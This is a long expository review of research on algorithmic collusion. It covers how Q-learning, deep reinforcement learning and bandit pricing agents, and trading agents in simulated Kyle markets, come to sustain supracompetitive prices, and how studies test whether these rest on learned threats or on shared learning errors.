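The figure is also less striking when compared with earlier stages of training. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of undercuts were unprofitable. After 30,000 periods, the share was 29%. When an undercut was profitable, the typical gain was a few hundredths of a percent or less, but this is also weak evidence of a deterrent. If both firms charge about 1.56, which gives a profit gain of 30%, the best undercut raises profit by only 1% in one period. Averaged over 100 periods, that is a hundredth of a percent, even if the rival never reacts.

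The price paths are better evidence. In the cases where the undercut was unprofitable, the rival cut its price in response, and both agents then gradually returned to high prices. Frick's experiment shows that a faster learner can reach this pattern in 50,000 periods, but not that such learners do so reliably.

### Deep-learning agents that settle lower

Other deep-learning agents often end up close to the Nash price in the same market. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) paired each of several algorithms with a copy of itself and ran every pairing 50 times. They counted a run as competitive if the two firms' prices were close together and the average price index over the last 10,000 periods was below 0.05.

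| Algorithm | Competitive runs, logit demand |
|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation, any price in the range | 76% |
| Proximal policy optimisation, 15 prices | 40% |
| Deep Q-network, 15 prices | 38% |
| Soft actor-critic, any price in the range | 12% |
| Q-learning with a table, 15 prices | 0% |

A deep Q-network is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the probability of each price directly, in small steps. Deng and colleagues think it does better because it keeps exploring as part of its ordinary learning, while tabular Q-learning can get stuck at a poor set of prices. Their follow-up study, *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-networks stay near the Nash price with logit demand after 100,000 periods of learning.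 Soft actor-critic, the method Frick used, was the least competitive of the deep-learning methods in the 2024 study.

The more competitive results may partly reflect how the deep-learning agents were tuned. Deng and colleagues chose the agents' learning rates and discount factors by training each one against a rival that always charged the Nash price, and kept the settings that reached that price fastest. This checks that an agent can find the best reply to a simple rival, but it may also favour agents that settle at the Nash price against any rival. The results also depend heavily on the market. When all customers bought from the cheaper firm, only one of the five algorithms ever ended at competitive prices, in 46% of its runs, and none did when each firm could also serve only a limited number of customers.

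The same algorithm can reach low prices in one study and high prices in another. The version of proximal policy optimisation that could charge any price ended with a mean price index of 0.004 in the logit market of Deng and colleagues. Frick reports that proximal policy optimisation reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price an hour, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also found that both proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-networks can reach supracompetitive prices in a simulated market. The prices an algorithm reaches therefore depend as much on its settings and the market as on which algorithm it is.

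Most of these experiments also give both firms identical settings, which real competitors would have no reason to choose. In the follow-up study, two Q-learning agents with different learning rates competed. The faster learner tended to charge less and earn more, especially when the rates were far apart. A firm could therefore gain by switching to a program that learns faster, even if two programs with the same settings had learned to keep prices high.

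## Whether learned price wars are punishments

When Calvano and colleagues forced one of their programs to undercut, a price war followed. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to deter undercutting with a threat. If they are right, each program keeps its price high because of what a cut would lead to, and the third of the five tests checks for this kind of dependence on consequences. Later studies have reproduced the price war but disputed the conclusion.

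### The forced-deviation test

The experimenters wait until both programs have settled. They then override only one of them, for one period, and make it charge the price that earns the most against the rival's current price. If both were charging 1.775, for example, that price is about 1.61. In the next period the program goes back to its own table, and the experimenters follow both prices until they settle again.

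In the original study, by Calvano and colleagues, the rival cut its price too, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. With later periods included, more than 95% of the cuts lost money, typically 3–4% of discounted profit. Larger and smaller cuts nearly always lost money too.

Two other results made this look like a threat. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't react to a cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. And when the experimenters imposed a small price cut, both prices fell below the imposed level before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices merely drifting back to their earlier level should not first fall further.

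Some details fit the punishment interpretation less well. A rival that had been charging 1.78 dropped to about 1.54 whether the other program's cut was large or small. The program that the experimenters had forced to cut also charged a low price in the following period, although its rival's last price had been high, so it caused part of its own loss. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that algorithms can learn schemes of reward and punishment that don't depend on the rival's actions, in which case self-punishment keeps prices high.

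### What repeated-game theory requires of a threat

The classic threat in economics is the grim trigger, which James Friedman analysed in 1971. Firms charge the high price until someone undercuts, then charge the Nash price forever. In the 1980s Dilip Abreu generalised this to schemes in which a price war can end, and a firm that departs from its part in the war sets off a new one. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain, such a scheme has to make it unprofitable to depart from the agreed prices, and punishing has to be in the punisher's own interest for the threat to be credible.

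Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate Abreu's condition. In words, it is:

profit gained by departing for one period ≤ value of staying on the current path − value of the punishment path

Both values are discounted future profits. The condition has to hold at every point, including in the middle of a price war. If it does, deviating over several periods can't be profitable either. The forced-deviation test checks only the prices at which a pair has settled, usually one or two of the 225 states. Calvano and colleagues examined the other states separately and found that the programs very rarely played the best reply in all of them, though the average shortfall was less than 2%.

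### Price wars after a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one firm's price up to the monopoly level in each pair. The rival's price fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average.

A threat that deters undercutting can also punish price increases, even though a firm that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival and needs no deterring. The example rule in the previous section starts a price war after any difference between the two firms' prices, upward or downward, and still makes undercutting unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour is "admissible in equilibrium". Their finding shows that the drop in price is not specific to undercutting, which makes it weaker evidence of a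 threat. They also observed algorithms that settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and penalised departures from them, which is hard to explain as a scheme for raising profits.

Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. A program's entries for unfamiliar states may still reflect early exploration, when the best price was about 1.58. If so, a program that normally charges 1.775 will cut its price whenever it enters an unfamiliar state. This can't explain the whole drop, because the observed replies were lower than 1.58.

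### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. A strategy then only has to specify a price for each of the four possible outcomes of the last period. Each firm has 16 strategies, so it is possible to check all 256 pairs. With a discount factor of 0.95 and little exploration, three pairs are equilibria:

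- both firms always charge the Nash price;
- both play the grim trigger;
- both play "win-stay, lose-shift", which is the example rule above.

They then constructed a pair of strategies, for firms A and B, that passes the forced-deviation test without being an equilibrium. Both firms charge the low price after A alone has undercut, and the high price after anything else. If an experimenter forces A to undercut, both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. A earns 0.58 over the first two periods instead of 0.66, so the cut loses money. But A never reacts when B undercuts, so B can earn 9% more by undercutting in every period.

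The example proves that the price pattern doesn't imply an equilibrium, but it describes the usual pair poorly. B would profit from undercutting, so forcing B to undercut would show that the pair isn't in equilibrium. If such pairs were common, Calvano and colleagues would have found many more profitable cuts than they did.

Simulations of the two-price market better show what programs tend to learn. Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both firms playing win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% with both playing the grim trigger and 3.6% with both always charging the Nash price. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that aren't equilibria. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices weren't supported by an equilibrium threat. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which Q-learners' high prices rest on grim triggers, and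 others under which they rest on "naive collusion", which is generally not an equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues emphasise that most runs failed to learn a threat. But 41% of runs is a large share for one pair out of 256. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that the most successful Q-learning algorithms in a similarly simplified market learn win-stay, lose-shift.

The timing in the two-price simulations supports the view that consequences shape what the programs learn. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only when each firm explores less than about 29% of the time, and exploration fell below that level after about 12,300 periods. Almost no pairs played the strategy before then, and the share that did began to climb towards 41% afterwards. Nobody can repeat the full check with 15 prices, because the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits.

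In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026, Den Boer and colleagues also object that the programs learn too slowly to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1% of a firm's total discounted profit, and the programs settle long after that. Slow learning is a good reason not to buy such a program, but it doesn't show whether the price wars the program eventually learns are threats.

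### An audit of frozen policies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning in their 1,024 trained pairs and examined the complete tables. They first repeated the one-period cut, which lost money in 946 pairs (92%). On average, the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 in that period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

Because the rival's table no longer changes, they could then calculate the most profitable deviation against it, a sequence of prices that takes every reaction into account. Switching to this sequence raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing their best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

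An invented example shows how a single price cut can lose money when a longer plan makes money. Suppose both firms charge 1.775 and earn 0.322 a period. The rival prices low for a while after any cut, so a firm that undercuts once and then returns to its old table ends up worse off. But the rival's table also has a gap. If the rival charged 1.85 last period and the other firm charged 1.66, the rival charges 1.85 again. A firm that gets prices to those levels can keep charging 1.66 and earn 0.38 every period. Even if getting there takes two periods at 0.25 each, the plan is worth 14% more than keeping the old price.

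By Abreu's condition, whenever such a plan is profitable, a one-period departure from the program's own table must also be profitable at some point in the plan. The weakness therefore lies in states that the pair seldom visits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute it to training. As exploration fades, prices stay within a small set of states, and the programs stop improving their estimates for the rest of the table. Those estimates can be wrong even when the program is right about the prices it keeps charging. On this account, prices stay high because neither program ever tries the plan that would earn it more.

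In another audit, each trained agent faced a scripted grim trigger, a rival that cooperates until it is undercut and then starts a permanent price war. Both started from a cooperative price, and 77% of the agents undercut the rival within four periods. This shows that the frozen tables contain no general rule for dealing with a rival that punishes. The agents might still be able to learn one, since none had trained against this rival and all had learning switched off. The test is also harsh if the starting price differs from the one an agent had settled on, because the agent then begins in an unfamiliar state.

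The audit also compared each agent's replies to different rival prices with the replies that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. This is weaker evidence against a threat, because a punishment doesn't have to be the most profitable reply in the current period.

### The random and hand-built controls

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also asked whether a threat is needed to explain the return to high prices. With both tables fixed and only 225 possible states, a pair must eventually revisit a state, after which its prices either stay constant or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the trained pairs (89%), every starting state led to the same end point. Such a pair returns to its old prices after any disturbance, such as a price cut or a price rise.

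Another 1,024 pairs, used for comparison, had their tables filled with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took 14 periods on average, compared with 99% and 5 periods for the trained pairs. A return to the old price is likely even without training, but training makes it faster and more reliable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this their pivotal test, but it can't rule out a threat of punishment. Two firms that both play win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from every state, even though their threat is real. Calvano and colleagues had reported that 92% of their sessions returned from every state, and took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. The random tables also don't explain why the rival's price drops. Nine of the 15 possible prices are lower than 1.775, so a randomly chosen reply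 would be a price cut about 60% of the time, whereas in the trained pairs the rival's price fell after an undercut 99% of the time.

The hand-built control addresses the worry that a table with one period of memory is too crude to encode a threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two threats into tables of the same size. The first charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second was a grim trigger that used its own last price to track whether a price war had begun. They tested both against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then stopped. The first table kept its price low for five periods and then returned to cooperation, while the grim trigger never returned. A table of this size can therefore encode a clear threat, but the learned tables had no such orderly structure.

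### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), defend their original interpretation by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if prices stay high because a cut would lead to losses, and spurious if the programs have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. They argue that the difference comes from how the programs explore. Programs that try prices at random learn genuine collusion. Exploration can also be mechanical. For example, if the table starts with very high values, each price the program tries earns less than its value in the table, so the program moves on to the next without any random choice. Calvano and colleagues class the resulting high prices as spurious.

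Their case for genuine collusion rests on the price wars and on the effect of the discount factor, the weight the programs give to the future. Profits fell steadily as that weight was reduced, as one would expect if later losses deter price cuts. The audit of frozen tables doesn't account for this result. But in the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in either kind of threat fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, although theory predicts that patience makes threats easier to sustain. Calvano and colleagues had noted in 2020 that Q-learning works badly at such values, so this may be a failure of learning rather than evidence about deterrence.

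The two sides also appear to disagree about how close the programs come to playing a best reply. The 2020 study reported that both programs played one in about half of the sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs using the original stopping rule, to check whether their own shorter training was the cause. The average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5% to 10.4%, and the one-period price cut still lost money in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but 10.4% is so far from 0.2% that training time is unlikely to explain the difference.

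Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the original figure instead measures the gain from departing once and then following the program's own table. The 2020 paper is ambiguous on this point. It solves a system of linear equations, which suits a calculation that holds the program's later choices fixed, but it calls the result the best response to the rival's strategy. If the original calculation allowed for every possible plan, the two studies contradict each other. If it didn't, both can be right, and the deterrence is incomplete because it works against a single price cut but not against a well-planned series of them.

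Sivachandran and Paleja's experiment targets reactions more directly, but it doesn't settle whether they keep prices high. They assume that colluding Q-learners follow one of Abreu's schemes, then reduce a program's reward when its choices depend on whether its rival has just defected. Collusion fell substantially, but the method also steers learning towards the competitive outcome, so the fall in prices can't be attributed to the loss of the threat alone.

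The audit covers only one market, 15 prices and programs that learn with a table. The argument that prices must eventually repeat depends on a finite number of states, so it doesn't apply to a neural network that can charge any price. Frick's deep-learning agents, for instance, sometimes responded to a cut by gradually returning to high prices, but most of the cuts were profitable. Searching for the best deviation would reveal more about such agents than forcing another one-period cut.

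For tabular Q-learning, the evidence on the third test differs between training and use. During training, the programs reach lower prices when later profits count for less or when they have no record of a rival's price cut. Their behaviour therefore depends on its consequences, and their reply to an undercut is probably a product of past profits and losses, not just an accident. Once learning stops, there is only weak evidence that a program's table accounts for what a rival would do next. Programs have missed gains of 10% or more against the one rival they had trained with, which they would not have done if their tables accounted for that rival's reactions.

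## High prices from learners that cannot punish

A program without data on its rival's prices can't detect a price cut, so it can't punish one. Pairs of such programs can still settle close to the monopoly price. Most of these programs are bandit algorithms, which retailers have practical reasons to use.

### Pricing by experiment

A large online retailer has to price a huge number of products without knowing how demand for each one responds to its price. It can find out by charging random prices for a while, but many customers then see a price that earns less than the best one. Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy (2019), in *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments*, propose a bandit algorithm that reduces the earnings lost in such experiments by using economic theory about how customers choose.

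In an earlier version of their paper, the program's aim is to maximize long-run profit. But the program models its profit as depending only on its own price and on chance, so when a rival's price cut takes away customers, it treats the loss as random.

At least one company, the daily-deals marketplace Groupon, has run related price experiments in a live market. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2017) describes a learning policy used there that makes only a few price changes, and reports a field study that found a significant effect on revenue and bookings. That result concerns a single seller's program, while the studies below cover competitors that each run one.

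### When two firms' experiments move together

Suppose two firms have no costs, and the first firm's sales are

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.5 p₂

with the same formula, reversed, for the second. A firm's best price is half of (1 + 0.5 × the rival's price). The Nash price is 0.667, where each firm earns 0.444. The joint-profit price is 1, where each earns 0.5.

Each firm now fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, leaving out the rival's price. If the two firms have varied their prices independently, the rival's price only shifts the line up or down. With a rival that charges 0.667 on average, the firm estimates q = 1.333 − p and chooses 0.667, which is the right price even though its model is wrong.

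If the two prices always moved together, every rise in the firm's own price came with an equal rise in the rival's, which sent some customers back. The firm therefore estimates its demand as q = 1 − p + 0.5p = 1 − 0.5p and chooses a price of 1. It underestimates by half how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. With the rival's price at 1, the firm could earn 0.5625 instead of 0.5 by cutting its own price to 0.75, but it has no records of days when the rival's price stayed the same while its own changed.

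Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, showed that programs can arrive at high prices in this way without any link between them. Their survey, *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms* (2021), explains clearly that the firms believe customers are less sensitive to price than they really are. The first paper's abstract is confusing on this point because it says that the firms "overestimate" their own price sensitivity. The effect of a price on sales is a negative number, and the firms' estimate of it is too close to zero.

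The straight-line example is what the paper's online appendix calls "almost correct" intuition. It takes the correlation between the two prices as given, when the programs' own choices have to produce it. To explain where the correlation comes from, Hansen and colleagues analysed a bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which always charges the price with the highest index:

index = average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

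Here *t* is the current period and *n* is the number of times the program has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices with few trials. In the example market, suppose that each firm can charge only 0.8 or 1:

| Rival's price | Profit from charging 0.8 | Profit from charging 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The low price, 0.8, earns more whatever the rival charges. Each program begins by trying both prices once. If sales have no random variation, the two programs then have identical records. If they tried the prices in the same order, both recorded 0.48 for the low price and 0.50 for the high one. If they tried them in opposite orders, both recorded 0.56 for the low price and 0.40 for the high one. Because the programs also follow the same rule, they charge the same price in every later period. Each new result is therefore 0.48 for the low price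 or 0.50 for the high one, and the results of any early mismatch count for less and less in the averages. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of periods with the low price shrinks to zero.

Random variation in sales can break the symmetry. Hansen and colleagues simulated a market with 91 possible prices, a Nash price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They ran it 500 times at each of seven noise levels, for two million periods a run. Three of those levels show the pattern:

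| Random variation in each period's profit | Median price | Runs with the two prices within one cent | Share of attainable profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to ±10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| up to ±1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

The last column compares each firm's profit with the most it could have earned given its rival's prices. Firms with clearer data charged more and fell further short of that maximum.

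Two further experiments support the idea that correlation is the cause. When one firm matched the other's price, making the correlation perfect, prices were close to the monopoly benchmark even with heavy noise. The median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level when both firms used a simpler bandit algorithm that picks a random price 1% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how well independent price experiments prevent high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that repeatedly fit a demand model and charge the price it predicts is best. It finds high prices even when the firms experiment independently, because repeated fitting and repricing makes their prices move together. It contrasts this with two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which independent experiments alone lead to the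 Nash price. An older result suggests that small modelling choices matter. As Hansen and colleagues recount, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that such firms reach the Nash price if they know the slope of their demand line and estimate only its intercept. If they know the intercept and estimate the slope, they reach the monopoly price. If they have to estimate both, almost any price can result, depending on where they start.

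Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Amazon prices from 2014 and 2015. Across 830 products, the correlation between the top two sellers' prices was mostly near 0 or near 1. Products with steadier demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, had more closely correlated prices, and their top sellers charged more relative to other sellers. This is weak evidence for the mechanism because Hansen and colleagues could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they do not claim that it produced these prices.

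### Coupled estimates

In another setting, random experiments did not prevent the problem. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, gave two programs $2 each and let each choose whether to put it into a shared pot. The pot is multiplied by *g*, a number between 1 and 2, and split equally. If *g* is 1.8 and both programs put their money in, each gets $3.60. If neither does, each keeps $2. If only one does, it gets $1.80 and the other ends up with $3.80. Keeping the money always earns a program more, as charging the lower price does in the table above.

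Both programs use Q-learning with a single state, so they have no memory of earlier rounds. The discount factor is 0.9, but with one state the future adds practically the same amount to both options and can't favour either. The programs choose at random 10% of the time. In simulations with a high *g*, they nevertheless cooperated most of the time, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both pay in, each occasionally experiments with keeping its money and earns 3.80. Its estimate for keeping rises until it exceeds the estimate for paying in.
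2. One program switches to keeping. Paying in now earns the other only 1.80, so it soon switches as well.
3. With both keeping, each earns 2, and the estimate for keeping falls quickly.
4. Neither program tries paying in often enough to learn how poorly it now pays, so that estimate stays high. Both go back to paying in at nearly the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two programs experiment at independent times, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do. To analyse the cycle, they treat learning as a smooth process and assume that both programs start with the same estimates. Coupling is then possible whenever the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). At *g* = 1.8 this threshold is 67%, so the programs would have to choose at random at least two-thirds of the time to rule coupling out. By their formula,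 coupled programs with a 10% exploration rate would prefer to pay in about 99% of the time.

This seems to conflict with the study by Hansen and colleagues, in which programs that experimented randomly set near-Nash prices. Those programs average all past profits at each price, while Banchio and Mantegazza's programs gradually forget old results, which lets their estimates swing back and forth. The two studies also use different games, and neither shows which difference matters.

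The cycle depends on the program learning quickly about the action it is using and slowly about the other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that when one action is best whatever the opponents do, a program learns to choose it if it updates all its estimates at the same speed and its opponents keep trying every action. The program can update at equal speeds without more experiments by calculating what each untried action would have earned.

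### What untried prices would have earned

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper firm and will pay up to 10. Each unit costs 2, and the Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. The programs have no memory and put no weight on future profit. They always charge the price with the highest estimated profit, and they try other prices only because the estimates start above any possible profit.

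When the programs updated only their earnings estimate for the price they had charged, the median price across 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When they also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, all 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 periods.

If both firms charge 8, each serves half the market and earns 3. A firm that calculates the profit from charging 7.90 finds that it would have served everyone and earned 5.90, so it undercuts. A firm that doesn't calculate this may still hold a low estimate for 7.90 from an earlier period when its rival charged less and it sold nothing, so it has no reason to try that price again. Half the market is worth 3 at a price of 8 but only 0.5 at a price of 3. The inflated starting estimates fall below 3 before they reach 0.5, so the firms can get stuck at a shared high price before a low one could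 hold them.

Calculating every alternative exactly requires knowing the rival's price and the demand curve. In a third version, Asker and colleagues had the programs use only the fact that customers buy no more when the price is higher. If a firm sells nothing at 8, it can then lower its estimates for every price above 8 too. This was enough to produce the same median price as before, 2.13, and the highest price was 3.84.

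Asker and colleagues' longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), reports that random experiments lowered prices much less than this simple piece of economic knowledge did. With five firms instead of two, prices showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level. The paper also argues that much of the simulation literature uses programs that ignore information any shopkeeper would use. If so, this kind of error may raise prices less often in well-designed commercial programs than in simulations.

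The results also differ from those of Calvano and colleagues, whose memoryless programs earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Those programs explored at random, at a rate that fell slowly, and sold differentiated products. Bandit algorithms without memory therefore reach high prices only with some designs and in some markets.

### A learner and a rival that ignores it

If only one firm learns by calculating the profit from untried prices, prices aren't guaranteed to be competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader that commits to a "no-regret" algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices the rival charged. A follower then chooses its own pricing strategy, which may be as simple as drawing prices at random with fixed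 odds, regardless of what the leader charges.

Suppose costs are zero and one customer per round buys from the cheaper seller, paying at most 1. The follower draws its prices so that the chance of exceeding any price *p* between 0.37 and 1 is 0.37/*p*, and it charges exactly 1 in 37% of rounds. The leader then earns an average of 0.37 a round at any price in that range. A slight change in the odds makes a price just below 1 the most profitable for the leader, which learns to charge it. The follower sells whenever it draws a lower price, and it also earns about 0.37 a round on average. The customer pays about 0.74 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero.

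Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a fixed share of the monopoly revenue whenever the leader uses any no-regret algorithm and the follower earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The proven share is small, but their numerical results suggest that customers pay at least 74% of the monopoly price on average. If the leader's algorithm meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition, the follower can choose its prices with a set of odds at which neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm. By contrast, prices become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms and the seller with the lower price makes every sale.

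Neither algorithm contains a threat, but the leader's learning partly discourages undercutting, as a threat would. The follower could earn nearly 1 in a round by charging slightly less than the leader. If it did so every time, the leader would learn to charge less. A follower that chooses its odds for their long-run profit takes that reaction into account, even if it never reacts to the leader.

*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects that this isn't collusion, because one seller behaves competitively and only the other, the follower, doesn't. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that a regulator could identify the follower. The proposed audit checks, for each price a seller charged, whether another price would have earned more in the same rounds. The follower in the example fails, because in the rounds when it charged 0.40 it would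 have earned more than twice as much at 0.90. High prices are impossible if both sellers pass. The objection to the word "collusion" is fair, but preventing programs from making threats still does not guarantee competitive prices.

### Strategy or shared error

A high price alone isn't enough to tell whether programs are deterring each other, making the same mistake, or responding to a rival that steers their learning. Price movements may not be enough either. Banchio and Mantegazza's programs defect and return to cooperation nearly together, which in a market would look like a price war followed by a truce. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcome is indistinguishable from collusion between firms that can't observe each other perfectly, so they count coupling as a form of collusion.

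Someone with access to the programs can run the forced-deviation test with learning switched off. A program without memory then keeps its price when a rival undercuts it, so the rival profits from the cut. With learning on, the same program may lower its price because its profits have fallen, which can look like retaliation. Another check is to give the programs the missing information about untried prices. This removed nearly all of the excess price among Asker and colleagues' memoryless programs. When they gave programs a record of past prices and some weight on future profit, the same information lowered prices significantly but not to the Nash level. The remaining excess is more plausibly strategic, and their analysis traces one source of it to the prospect of lower profits after a price cut.

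A mistaken learner arguably still pursues its proxy, but with a wrong model of what causes profit. There is good evidence that it does pursue the proxy. In low-noise simulations by Hansen and colleagues, the same algorithm found the correct monopoly price when one owner sold both products. Banchio and Mantegazza note that their programs always learn the best response to opponents whose behaviour is fixed. These programs choose actions for their estimated effect on profit and change them when the results change, so they can pass the third test. A bandit algorithm still fails the second, because it gives actions no credit for their later effects.

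But the reply explains the high price as a side effect of pursuing profit with bad data, not as a successful pursuit of profit. Each firm in the worked example could earn 12.5% more by cutting its price, and in the simulations with the least noise, firms missed 19% of the available profit. Both firms earn more at a price of 1 than at the Nash price, but neither program chose 1 for its effect on the rival, and better information would lead each to undercut the other. High prices may be the same kind of side effect among some simulated trading agents with a similar learning bias.

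Hansen and colleagues point out that firms may jointly benefit from being "willfully misspecified", meaning that they keep software that ignores competitors because it keeps prices high. In that case the high price would be a deliberate strategy of the people who chose the software, not of the software itself.

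## Trading agents that learn to restrain or move prices

On a financial exchange, an order can reveal what the trader knows. If someone starts buying a lot of a stock, others may conclude that good news is coming, and the price rises before the buyer has finished. In simulated markets of this kind, some learning agents have learned to trade less than they would under competition, and others have learned to move the price.

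### The Kyle market

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model in 1985. An informed trader knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of the trades and sets the price, but sees only the total of all orders. The informed trader can therefore hide its orders among those of the noise traders, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. When buying is heavy, the market maker can't tell whether good news or chance is behind it, so it raises the price, but by less than it would if it knew the cause was good news.

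Suppose an asset is usually worth 100 euros, and two speculators learn that this time it will be worth 112. The market maker sets

price = 100 + 0.01 × total orders

The noise traders' orders average zero, so the expected results are:

| Orders | Average price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 400 | 108.00 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Both buy 300 | 106.00 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
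| First buys 450, second 300 | 107.50 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

The first row is the Nash outcome. Both agents earn more if each buys only 300, because each unit one buys raises the price for the other. But each could then gain 225 by buying more.

Assuming a fixed price rule overstates the gain from restraint. In Kyle's model, the market maker adjusts the rule to how informed traders behave. If they trade less on their news, a total order of a given size implies a bigger gap between price and value, so the market maker moves the price further for each unit. With two speculators, this cuts the gain from restraint from 12.5% to about 6%.

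### Restraint through price triggers

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learning programs. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated this working paper in July 2025 without peer review. In each period, the programs trade a new short-lived asset whose value they all know. Each program also sees the previous period's price and value, but not the other programs' orders.

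The market also has investors who ignore short-term news, selling when the price is above the asset's usual value and buying when it is below. The market maker wants to avoid pricing errors and a large stock of unsold assets. The price mostly balances buying and selling when there are many investors who ignore news, as in the example, and mostly reflects the market maker's guess about value when there are few, as in Kyle's original model.

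The programs earned more than the Nash profit across a wide range of settings. When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, they did so through a price-trigger strategy, which economists have studied since a 1984 paper by Edward Green and Robert Porter. Under this strategy, traders hold back as long as the price moves about as much as restrained trading would move it. If it moves too far, they trade aggressively for a while.

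In the example, suppose the noise traders' orders typically vary by 20 units, which moves the price by 20 cents. If both speculators hold back, the price stays close to 106. If one deviates and orders 450, the price rises to about 107.50, which stands out. Two periods of aggressive trading then cost that speculator 400, if later news is similar, which is more than the 225 it gained. If noise orders typically vary by 500 units instead, the price moves by 5 euros, and an extra 1.50 is hard to notice.

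Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers can't sustain restraint when noise is high or too few investors ignore the news. When too few do, the market maker prices mainly by inference, so speculators have to trade cautiously to protect what they know, and the price then reveals too little about who traded how much.

The programs learn this strategy without being programmed to use it. While their rivals still choose at random, aggressive orders are very profitable, so all the programs adopt them. Once all of them trade aggressively, the estimated value of doing so falls. Through occasional experiments, the programs then find that restraint earns more after a moderate price move. After a large move, aggressive orders still have the highest estimated value, so the programs use them, and this acts as the punishment.

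### Restraint through discarded orders

With more noise, the trigger strategy breaks down, but the programs still earn extra profit. Dou and colleagues attribute the profit to a learning bias they call "over-pruning", in which the programs discard aggressive orders too early.

Suppose the other speculator buys 400 and noise traders are equally likely to buy 600 or sell 600. An order of 400 then earns either 4,000 or −800, an average of 1,600, while an order of 300 earns either 3,300 or −300, an average of 1,500. The larger order is better on average. But with a learning rate of 0.1, one loss lowers the program's estimate for the larger order from 1,600 to 1,360 (ignoring future profits), and the program switches to the smaller order. The estimate for the larger order then stays too low until the program tries that order again. After a lucky draw, the program soon corrects an estimate that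 is too high, because it keeps choosing that order. Smaller orders can also be underestimated after a bad draw, but their profits vary less.

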